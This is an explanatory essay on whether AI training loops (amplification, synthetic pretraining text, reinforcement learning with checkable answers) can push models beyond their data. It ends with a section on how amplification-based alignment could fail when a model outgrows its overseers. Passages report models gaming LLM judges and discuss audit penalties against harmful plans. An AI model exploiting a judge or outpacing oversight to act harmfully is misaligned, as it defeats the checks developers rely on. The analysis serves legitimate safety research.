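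One of the people who replied to Dai gave different numbers. They put the world's high-quality web text at 160 trillion tokens at most, and compared this with 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek V3 and 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, two Chinese models. The training-set sizes match those that Epoch AI lists:

| Model | Released | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of 160 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 | 0.2% |
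| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4.9 (an estimate) | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 15 | 9% |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 36 | 23% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 10% |

The figure of 160 trillion is plausible but too precise. If 10% to 40% of 510 trillion tokens are usable, that leaves 51 to 204 trillion before any repetition, and the 510 trillion estimate is very uncertain.

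The same person inferred that companies probably can't train models with more than about 10 trillion weights. This estimate seems to come from a common rule that a model uses computation most efficiently when trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which gives 8 trillion weights for 160 trillion tokens. But the rule only describes the most efficient choice, and developers can also repeat text or train a larger model on fewer tokens per weight. Epoch AI calculated that larger models could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computation before progress levelled off.

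The table also shows that Dai overstated how much text developers have used. Even Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about 1% of the 3,100 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the whole web, including private messages. Elon Musk has claimed that AI training has exhausted all human data, but OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this. But much of the unused text is private or low-quality. In one test that Villalobos and colleagues cite, a model did best with the top 10% of a web crawl, and the rest was no more useful than repeating that 10%.

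The remaining supply may also run out soon. Epoch AI found that training sets had grown by a factor of 2.7 each year. If the training sets of Qwen3's successors grew at that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the middle of 2027. However, the comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* points out that estimates of how much text models need come from public research that mostly assumed unlimited data. Companies that spend years looking for ways to make models learn more from each token may find some.

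Villalobos and colleagues calculated that paying ten million people to type all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Models write much more cheaply. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is three times the size of DeepSeek V3's training set. Models can therefore produce enough text, so the question is whether text that a model produces from human text can teach the next model anything more.

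### Why computation can make fixed data more useful

The *data-processing inequality* seems to imply that it can't. Let W be something about the world, D the text people wrote about it, and S anything a model produces from D alone. Then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

Here, I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone lived in one of 16 equally likely villages, so there are four bits of uncertainty, and their diary supplies three bits. A perfect reader of the diary can narrow the choice to two villages. If a model has only the diary to work from, no reader of its essays can narrow the choice further, however many essays it writes.

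Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss a similar rule about the length of programs. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x. For any computation f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. Applied to mathematics, this rule has a strange consequence. A short program can print every theorem that follows from a set of axioms by checking all possible proofs. By this measure, all the theorems together contain hardly more information than the axioms. Mathematicians have nevertheless learned a great deal by deriving them, without making any new observations.

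Neither measure accounts for computation time. The number RSA-2048, which Barnes and Christiano used as an example, determines its two prime factors, so the factors give a reasoner with unlimited computing power no new information, but anyone else would learn something from being told them.

In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed *V-information* as a measure of what a limited reasoner can use. Let V be the set of predictors that the reasoner is able to run. H_V(Y) is the average surprise, in bits, of the best predictor in V when it has to guess Y without seeing X. H_V(Y | X) is the same quantity when it can see X. The usable information that X provides about Y is

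I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

For example, let X be a string of ten random bits, and let Y be whether it contains an odd number of ones. X determines Y, so the mutual information is one bit. But suppose the predictors in V can only give each position a fixed weight, add up the weights of the ones and turn the total into a probability. The best of them predicts Y no better than a coin toss, so the V-information is zero. If a program then counts the ones and adds a digit for "odd" or "even" to the string, the V-information rises to one bit, even though the program used no outside information.

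Amplification followed by distillation can do the same for anything the data imply but a single call can't derive. The data-processing inequality is therefore an argument against the loop only where the data don't determine the answer.

V-information concerns the prediction of one chosen thing. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much structure a limited learner can extract from a whole dataset. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimises

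|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data for someone who already has the program. For the best program, the first term is the data's *epiplexity* and the second is its *time-bounded entropy*. A long string of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy.

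They tested whether computation can create epiplexity by using cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, where a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the result. They did this for three rules that are about equally simple:

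- Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, and there was little to learn.
- Under rule 30, the result looked random to the models, and they made no progress.
- Under rule 54, the models kept improving as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

So computation without outside data can produce noise, but it can also produce a lot for a limited learner to learn. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, is a more practical example. The rules of chess and the training method fit into a short program, yet the trained network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

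Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns is useful. Their estimates also come from training particular networks, and a better learner might find structure where these networks found none.

Another of their results concerns models that imitate people. Such a model isn't necessarily limited to the reasoning that went into the text, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. A mystery writer may choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, while a model has to reason from the clues to predict the name before the detective reveals it.

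In a small test of this, a program made up a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, then used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The researchers hid part of the table from a model and trained it to predict the sequence. The model learned to use the visible part and to estimate the hidden part from the symbols it had already seen. The program had never made such an estimate. This shows that a model that learns to predict a text isn't strictly limited to the reasoning that produced it, but the inference is too simple to show that pretraining teaches models to reason better than scientists.

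### What more thinking can't supply

One person who replied to Dai accepted that reasoning can make unusable information usable, but argued that this is all it can do. In their terms, thinking makes V-information approach Shannon's measure (the mutual information above) but never exceed it. They thought this would limit HCH too, and made three related points.

First, reasoning can't replace missing evidence. If nobody recorded how many people crossed a particular bridge on 3 May 1890, and no surviving record depends on the number, a tree of a billion careful people can at best give a sensible range. The bartender's recipe in the salt example worked only because it already implied the solubility of sugar.

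They also noted that even when an answer follows from what we know, measuring it often takes much less work than deriving it. The melting point of a new compound follows, at least approximately, from the laws of quantum mechanics. Calculating it may take a huge amount of computation, while a chemist can heat a sample in an afternoon. A loop without outside information would have to do the calculation.

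The last point concerns chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, that the forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and that a forecast is useless once its error reaches 10 degrees. The forecast then stays useful for

2 × log₂(10 / 0.1) ≈ 13 days

A forecaster who reasons perfectly can still predict the weather only the same 13 days ahead. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would add only another 20 days. Because all measurements have finite precision, there is always a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather in detail, however well they understand the atmosphere.

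Even then, a reasoner can learn useful probabilities. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer who can't predict a chaotic system's exact state far ahead may still learn how often it will be in each kind of state. For example, we can't know in March whether it will rain on 10 July, but we can estimate the chance from how often it rains in July. An agent that keeps taking measurements may not need long forecasts either. A pilot can land in gusty wind without predicting each gust a week earlier.

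These arguments affect some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Do the available data determine the answer? | What more thinking can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem from known axioms | Yes, if a proof exists | The whole task, in principle |
| Play chess perfectly | Yes | The whole task, in principle |
| Find the melting point of a new compound | Nearly, through known physics | Possibly the whole task, but measuring is usually cheaper |
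| Forecast one day's weather two months ahead | No | Probabilities only |
| Count the people on the bridge in 1890 | No | A sensible range |

If "arbitrary capability" means every possible ability, the arguments settle Dai's question. No reasoner can learn everything about the world by thinking, so no amount of iteration will give it every ability that depends on such knowledge. But Christiano had already conceded this, and the arguments don't refute his narrower claim, because they don't limit how well a reasoner can use the evidence it has, including how well it chooses what to measure next.

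They also don't explain the observation that prompted Dai's question. AI companies rely on RLVR mostly for mathematics and code, where missing evidence is rarely the difficulty. A proof checker is a fixed program whose verdict follows from the proof and the rules of logic, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it. If a model does better with a checker than without one, the checker is making up for the model's limited ability to work out or recognise what follows from information it already has. In the Knights and Knaves experiments, for example, each puzzle contained everything needed to solve it, yet Qi and colleagues found that training with correct labels still beat the closed loop. That gap must come from the models or the training method.

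Evidence matters more for the practical question of how fast AI systems could improve once they do most of the research themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that such systems could invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and that developers could then gather the data for each job in a few months. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that this account leaves out many difficulties that would significantly slow progress. Neither position requires reasoning to replace all evidence. The main question is how little evidence a very good learner would need, and nobody has yet built the learner that Forethought describes.

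### Training on text that models wrote

Early experiments with synthetic text were discouraging. Shumailov and colleagues trained models on text from earlier models and found that over several rounds the outputs became less varied and less realistic. They called this *model collapse* and described it first in 2023 and then in *Nature* in 2024. Rare things disappear first. If a phrase appears in 1% of documents, a sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on a sample that misses it has no way to learn it.

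Errors also build up. Suppose models only have to learn the average height of a population. The first model trains on 100 real heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so its estimate is typically wrong by about 1 cm. It generates 100 heights around that estimate, and the next model learns from those alone. Each model adds its own error of about 1 cm. The errors partly cancel, but the hundredth model is typically wrong by 10 cm.

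The result is very different if nobody throws anything away. When each model trains on all the heights so far, including the real ones, the batch added in round t makes up only 1/t of the data and moves the average by 1/t as much. The expected squared error, in square centimetres, is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The typical error therefore stays below 1.3 cm after any number of rounds. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in which mixing human text with synthetic text reduced the damage in real models, so developers who keep the original data have much less reason to fear collapse.

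But keeping the real heights only stops the error from growing. The error never falls below the first model's 1 cm because, by the data-processing inequality, the synthetic heights contain no new information about the population. Synthetic text can help more than synthetic heights only if the computation that produces it makes something in the original text easier to use.

Reasoning is an obvious way to do this. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) tests it on two models with 8 billion weights each. Both were trained on 40 billion tokens, but with only 10 billion tokens of original text available. One model was trained on the original text four times, and the other was trained on it once, with added passages of reasoning about its content. At first the models did about equally well, but then the first levelled off or improved only slowly while the second kept improving. The difference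 was especially large on mathematics problems, where the answers follow from the question, so reasoning can add a lot.

This experiment doesn't necessarily show that the 10 billion tokens contained everything the second model learned. A model wrote the added passages, and if it had trained on trillions of tokens, it could have passed on knowledge from those. The same problem applies to Phi-4, a Microsoft model from 2024 with 14 billion weights. About 40% of its pretraining data was synthetic, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on tests of advanced science and mathematics. But larger models had written much of that synthetic text, so Phi-4 wasn't limited to what it could learn from a fixed set of human text.

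Yang's *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026) comes closer to testing a closed loop. A model generates further pretraining text from a fixed amount of human text, without help from any off-the-shelf instruction-tuned model. Yang reports that this improves the basic abilities a model gets from pretraining. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also trains the generator, rewarding it for text that helps the model in training while keeping the text faithful to the human originals.

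Researchers need such methods because training repeatedly on the same text has limits. Villalobos and colleagues report that about four passes over the same text can make up for having up to 75% less of it. According to work cited in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), models trained with more repetition eventually overfit, meaning they memorise the text and get worse at predicting anything else, even with unlimited computation.

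The type of synthetic text also matters. Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that training on rephrased web pages did no harm, while textbook-style text from a model worsened results when it made up a large share of the training data. This fits the idea that a generator should stay close to its sources, but doesn't explain why reasoning passages helped so much. That benefit could also change with scale. The experiment with added reasoning used 40 billion tokens, about 1/900 of Qwen3's training set, and a large model might already make many of the inferences that a small one needs written out.

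## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, 2024 to 2026

RLVR looks a lot like amplification in which a program decides which answers to keep, though Dai's question is based on the idea that AI companies use RLVR because amplification doesn't take models far enough. If RLVR is a form of amplification, the companies' choice to use it is evidence that one version of the loop works. The strength of this evidence depends on whether RLVR takes a model beyond what it could already do, which researchers have disputed since early 2025.

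### How the training works

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, count OpenAI's o1 model from 2024 among the first large-scale uses of RLVR for reasoning. A popular version of the method, called GRPO, has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, for example eight. Each contains a chain of thought and a final answer.
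2. A checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For code, the checker runs a set of tests. It ignores the reasoning.
3. A program compares each attempt with its group, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and attempts with a negative score less likely. The updated model then moves on to other problems.

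If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in a group of eight. RLVR therefore teaches a model mostly through problems it already solves some of the time, and this is central to much of the later dispute.

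### Whether it counts as amplification

Making eight attempts and using a checker gives better answers than making one attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to reach those answers in a single attempt, and the next round starts from the newly trained model. This is the same cycle as amplification and distillation. Christiano's own example of that cycle, AlphaGo Zero, also relied on results from outside the model.

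In RLVR, the model learns how to divide a problem without being told, whereas most experiments with decomposition left this to people. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied this in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned to build balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) before lopsided ones, and they remained unreliable on expressions such as 3 + (5 × (9 − 2)), where most of the operations are on the right. But they could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, so they had learned to reuse parts of solutions.

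RLVR replaces many attempts with one, but this doesn't always make the thinking faster, because that one attempt may be much longer than any of the originals. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found that most of the gain in an early reasoning model came from using chains of thought about 30 times longer. Distillation in Christiano's sense would shorten the chain of thought again.

There are also good reasons to distinguish the two methods. The checker only selects from answers that a single attempt could have given, a limit decomposition doesn't have. The checker also needs the right answer or a test for it in advance, and without either, the amplified system is no better than one attempt. One reader of the study by Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR isn't real amplification and can't drive an iterated loop, but later noted that the study had used fairly small models.

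Dai's premise therefore holds only in a narrow sense: companies have preferred a loop with a checker to a loop without one.

### Base models that catch up

If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1% with one attempt, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over all the problems in a test.

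Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem on one attempt but less likely to solve it in many. For example, a base model might solve one test problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

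Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models. On six sets of maths problems, they compared four base models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion) to versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one set, Minerva, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 with up to 1,024 attempts at each. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

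Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it could solve in one set, and found sound reasoning for 24 of the problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

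| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes good reasoning more frequent but adds none that the base model lacked, and that it gradually narrows the range of problems a model can solve. The table supports this less clearly than it may seem. Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which the score at k = 256 fell by less than one point. After that, the model improved by 16 points on its training problems but only 3 on new ones, which looks like overfitting to a small set. With another training algorithm, Reinforce++, the trained model stayed slightly ahead of the base model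 at k = 256 on all three sets they tested.

The comparison with distillation is more relevant to iterated amplification. A Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. A model can therefore acquire reasoning it lacked if it has a better teacher. In iterated amplification, the amplified system has to be that teacher. It must produce reasoning that one call to the model would almost never give, and picking the best of eight attempts doesn't do this.

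### Once in a million attempts

Some readers objected that a base model may be able to do a task but succeed too rarely to be useful. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task 82% of the time. Anyone who wants the task done would call this a new ability, even though the base model would probably succeed at least once in a million attempts.

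RLVR couldn't teach this 20-step task directly, because the model would almost never earn a reward. Training could start with four-step tasks, which the base model completes 6% of the time, so a group of eight attempts has a 40% chance of including a success. If this training raised the success rate per step to 90%, the model would complete the 20-step task 12% of the time, and RLVR could then train it on that task directly. Christiano's definition of reachability describes this kind of chain.

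A commenter replied that even these gains have a ceiling. Once every step is reliable, there is no more to gain from reliability, and a task that needs a step the model never gets right stays out of reach. This is a fair limit on the argument, but it leaves open how many valuable tasks consist entirely of steps that models can already do some of the time.

The choice of k also matters. With enough attempts, even a model that picks tokens at random would write any proof, so success at very large k says little about a base model's ability. Yue and colleagues recognised this and kept k at or below about a thousand. But when the base model fails to solve a problem within that limit, pass@k can't show whether its success rate is one in ten thousand or one in a trillion.

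### Checking the crossings

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested whether the published crossings could be due to chance. Researchers calculate pass@k for every k from the same set of attempts, so a few unusual problems can change the whole curve. Yang re-examined nine public models trained by RLVR, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. With the usual limits on answer length, only one model narrowly met the standard for a real crossing, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested.

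The length limits had also distorted the comparison. With 8,000 tokens per answer, one base model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% and 2% for two trained versions. Some of the apparent advantage of training at k = 1 therefore came from shorter answers. Yang then ran four models with a 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that were new to the test. The two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts, while the two with 7 billion showed no reliable loss.

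The effect exists, at least in small models, but its cause differs from the usual account. Yang found that training improved results on hard problems on average, with a few severe exceptions, whereas if RLVR only sharpened a model, it should help with easy problems and hurt with the hardest ones. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. On 2% to 3% of the problems that a base model could solve, the trained model got stuck in this way on a single wrong answer. Even when Yang gave them up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from, the trained models failed on most of these problems.

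This is a real drawback, but it hardly suggests that RLVR can't add anything. A developer might reduce it by keeping several models from different points in training, since one may be able to solve a problem that another is stuck on.

### Learning to combine skills

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that other researchers had trained for too short a time. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that its base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. The ProRL model is one of the two small models in which Yang confirmed a crossing. Both findings can be true, because a model can learn to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve others. Yang also used competition maths, which the base model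 had probably seen a lot of. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) notes that prolonged training has expanded models' abilities in less familiar areas, and finds that hard problems contribute most to this, although they raise the average score only modestly.

To test whether RLVR could teach a new ability, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions on strings of letters that models could not have seen before. For example, if f reverses a string and g writes it twice, then g(f(abc)) is cbacba. They first taught a model the individual functions, then used RLVR on combinations. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions, and the skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary training on the same data produced none of these results. In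 a post about the work, they report that RLVR on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them.

Something similar happens with real maths problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the second can't be solved without the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 70% to 80%.

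Because it's hard to rule out that pretraining had already taught these models how to combine things, two groups pretrained their own. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a tiny model on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran RLVR on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems as short as those in pretraining, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42% when the RLVR problems took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had practised. RLVR on problems that were much too easy or too hard brought no such gain.

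They also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. RLVR could extend simple examples from that setting to problems with 20 operations if the examples made up 1% of pretraining, but not if they made up 0.1%.

Abdulsalam and colleagues used an artificial language in which rules shorten strings, for example by turning "dff" into "b". The model had to reduce a long string to one given symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one at a time on the harder problems. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RLVR, it solved problems of this kind within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge rules. For example, it had combined "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a" into "bae becomes a".

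Distillation also aims to turn several steps into one, and here RLVR did it without anyone showing the model a shortcut. But the token limit made the problems hard, so the pretrained model might have solved them slowly with a higher limit. The experiment is better evidence that the loop can make reasoning more compact than that it can reach a wholly new kind of answer.

When the researchers trained the model only to imitate its own successful attempts, it improved quickly and then stalled. An attempt can succeed despite invalid steps, and imitation copies those steps too. RLVR also compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that appear mostly in failures. Iterated amplification usually distils by imitation, and it might benefit from adding this comparison.

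### When training finds nothing to reward

Other experiments have found firm limits. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers. Some questions asked for the result of a calculation, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version of the model learned to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to do both. After RLVR on longer questions, the first two levelled off at about 60% and 50% accuracy, and neither invented the method it lacked. The third reached at least 95% by learning which method suits which question.

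*OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed when a problem needed both, and almost never found a new strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models did combine programming skills, but stayed near zero on problems that called for a different kind of solution. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RLVR alone never got above 3% on chains of four string functions. Teaching the model some combinations directly first brought it to about 40%, and RLVR then raised this to about 50% with half as much training.

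*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by checking, before training, whether a model can carry out each step when the step is set up for it, and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it does both, RLVR makes the solution more frequent. Even a model that rarely puts the steps together can learn to do so if it succeeds often enough during training to earn a reward. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that could do every step reliably didn't improve at all, because none of their attempts was completely right. A model that can't do one of the steps probably needs other data first.

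This explains most of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested models mainly on school and competition maths, where base models already found most solutions, while Yuan and colleagues chose tasks where the model had learned the individual steps but not how to combine them. It also suggests that RLVR would meet an obstruction when every remaining problem is either easy or so hard that no attempt succeeds. Zhang and colleagues suggest retesting the model regularly and training it on problems that it fails on one attempt but solves in several. That would keep the loop going as long as such problems exist, but nobody knows how long that is.

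### Mathematics at the end of 2026

Most of the models in these studies are small, and the largest systems have gone much further. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult math problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI system had managed, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but that can explain only part of the increase.

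In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, which a program can check. OpenAI warns that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The collection includes a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A valid Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, so a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

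If a good share of these results hold up, it will be hard to argue that current methods limit models to a low level of mathematical ability. But the results don't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the newest systems also differ from older ones in size, pretraining data, and how long they run on each problem. Isolating it would require giving the base model the same problems and thousands of attempts at each, and OpenAI hasn't published such a test. The results are also weak evidence about a closed loop, because a proof checker or a known answer is available for much of mathematics.

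### What more training costs

In October 2025, Ord argued that RLVR would soon require too much computation to drive much further progress. On Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME problems, using 100 times more computation per question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same improvement from RLVR would take 10,000 times more training computation. He estimated that RLVR would need a million times more training computation to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next.

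One reason is that each attempt teaches the model little. An attempt of 10,000 tokens earns a single reward of 0 or 1, which provides at most one bit of outside information, while in pretraining the model can learn from every token.

Ord attributed the rapid gains so far to RLVR having started with very little computation. If RLVR uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RLVR raises the total used for training by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, as they appeared to be for Grok 4 in a chart from xAI, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before further gains required large increases in total computation.

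Ord's estimates are rough because they depend on lines drawn through a few points, on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers for computation, and they assume that the training method doesn't improve. Overall progress has not slowed since then. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the trend since late 2024. This doesn't refute Ord, because he allowed for another jump, and companies don't publish how much of their progress comes from RLVR. If he is right, RLVR might stall because nobody can pay for the next step, even if it has no ceiling in principle.

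### Tasks without an exact checker

For many tasks, a program can't grade a response by matching it to a known answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a reward of 0 or 1 is too crude when a response meets only some of a user's requirements. Developers often use a second language model as a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies judges that reason at length before giving a score, which lets developers spend more computation on supervision. This is amplification applied to the overseer. If the judge learned only from text and other models, this training loop is also nearly closed.

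Judges are easier to exploit than checkers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model for Indian languages against a judge that compared pairs of answers. When the task called for English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often just copied the source text. Mixing in problems with exact answers didn't work either, partly because the model almost always solved or almost always failed each one. The researchers left this training out of the released model.

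*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports more success from combining a judge with exact checks. The model learns to predict what a computer system will return. A judge scores each prediction on five criteria, and a program also checks some predictions exactly. The team found that the exact checks made it harder for the model to score well without being right. They also hid the model's reasoning from the judge so that the model couldn't raise its score by praising its own work. A small amount of exact checking may therefore keep a judge useful over a wider range of tasks, although the Indian-language model shows that this isn't guaranteed.

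Models could also write their own training tasks. One commenter suggested that inventing a new concept might take many rounds, with the model trained in each round writing the tasks for the next. No single model would need to be capable of the invention, as long as each could keep the process going. One risk is that the tasks become invalid, as more and more of the questions did in R-Zero, the system with a Challenger and a Solver. An exact checker would remove many of the invalid questions. If a model writes a program and asks which input makes it print a certain number, running the program shows whether an answer is right, and a question with no answer never earns a reward.

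That doesn't make the tasks worth solving. A model could write ten million valid puzzles of this kind and become very good at them without improving at anything else. In the experiments so far, people have nearly always chosen the kind of task, and that choice may contribute more to the results than the checker does.

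## What the limits mean for alignment proposals built on amplification

RLVR can make a model very good at mathematics and code without making anyone better at judging what else the model does. Christiano designed amplification so that the same process would make both the model and its overseer more capable. A ceiling on amplification therefore matters for safety even if companies have another way to build strong models.

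### The argument by induction

According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the aim is to let people build assistants of any level of power that can compete with unaligned AI and only try to help their operators. The case for safety works like a mathematical induction, in which the first link of a chain is sound and each link guarantees the next:

1. Developers start with a model that is aligned, meaning that it tries to help its operators. It is also too limited to do anything dangerous that they couldn't recognise.
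2. Many copies of an aligned model, working together with people, form a group that is aligned and more capable than one copy.
3. The group trains a new model that is more capable than one copy but less capable than the group, so the group can recognise any harmful plan the new model makes.
4. The new model is therefore aligned too, and it replaces the old one.

Inspecting a model's reasoning in full takes a lot of work, so the group does it only at random and penalises harmful behaviour heavily. Suppose the group audits 1% of actions and recognises every harmful action it audits. If the model gains 1 point for each harmful action it gets away with, a penalty of more than 99 points makes the expected score for a harmful action negative. If the group recognises only one in ten of the harmful actions it audits, the penalty has to exceed 999 points, and if it recognises none, no penalty is large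 enough.

The argument also depends on alignment carrying over to new tasks. A model that drafts honest invoices may not be safe in charge of the company's bank account. Small risks of losing alignment would also add up over many rounds. Christiano's answer was to preserve *corrigibility*, which Zhu describes as extreme caution about whether one is really helping. A corrigible model asks its overseer when it is unsure. Christiano's intuition was that a somewhat corrigible agent would want to become more corrigible, so small errors would shrink over the rounds. Zhu reports that he would be far more pessimistic about the agenda if this were false.

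### What a ceiling does to the argument

If amplification stops adding ability at some level, and developers train models only by distilling the group, the models stop improving too. They never overtake their overseers, so the argument still holds, and the developers have a safe system that is less capable than they had hoped.

RLVR removes this protection. Suppose we could measure ability on a single scale, and a group built by amplification alone can't get past 100. RLVR might produce a model at 80, then one at 95, then one at 120. The group may fail to recognise a harmful plan made by the model at 120, even if every earlier model was aligned.

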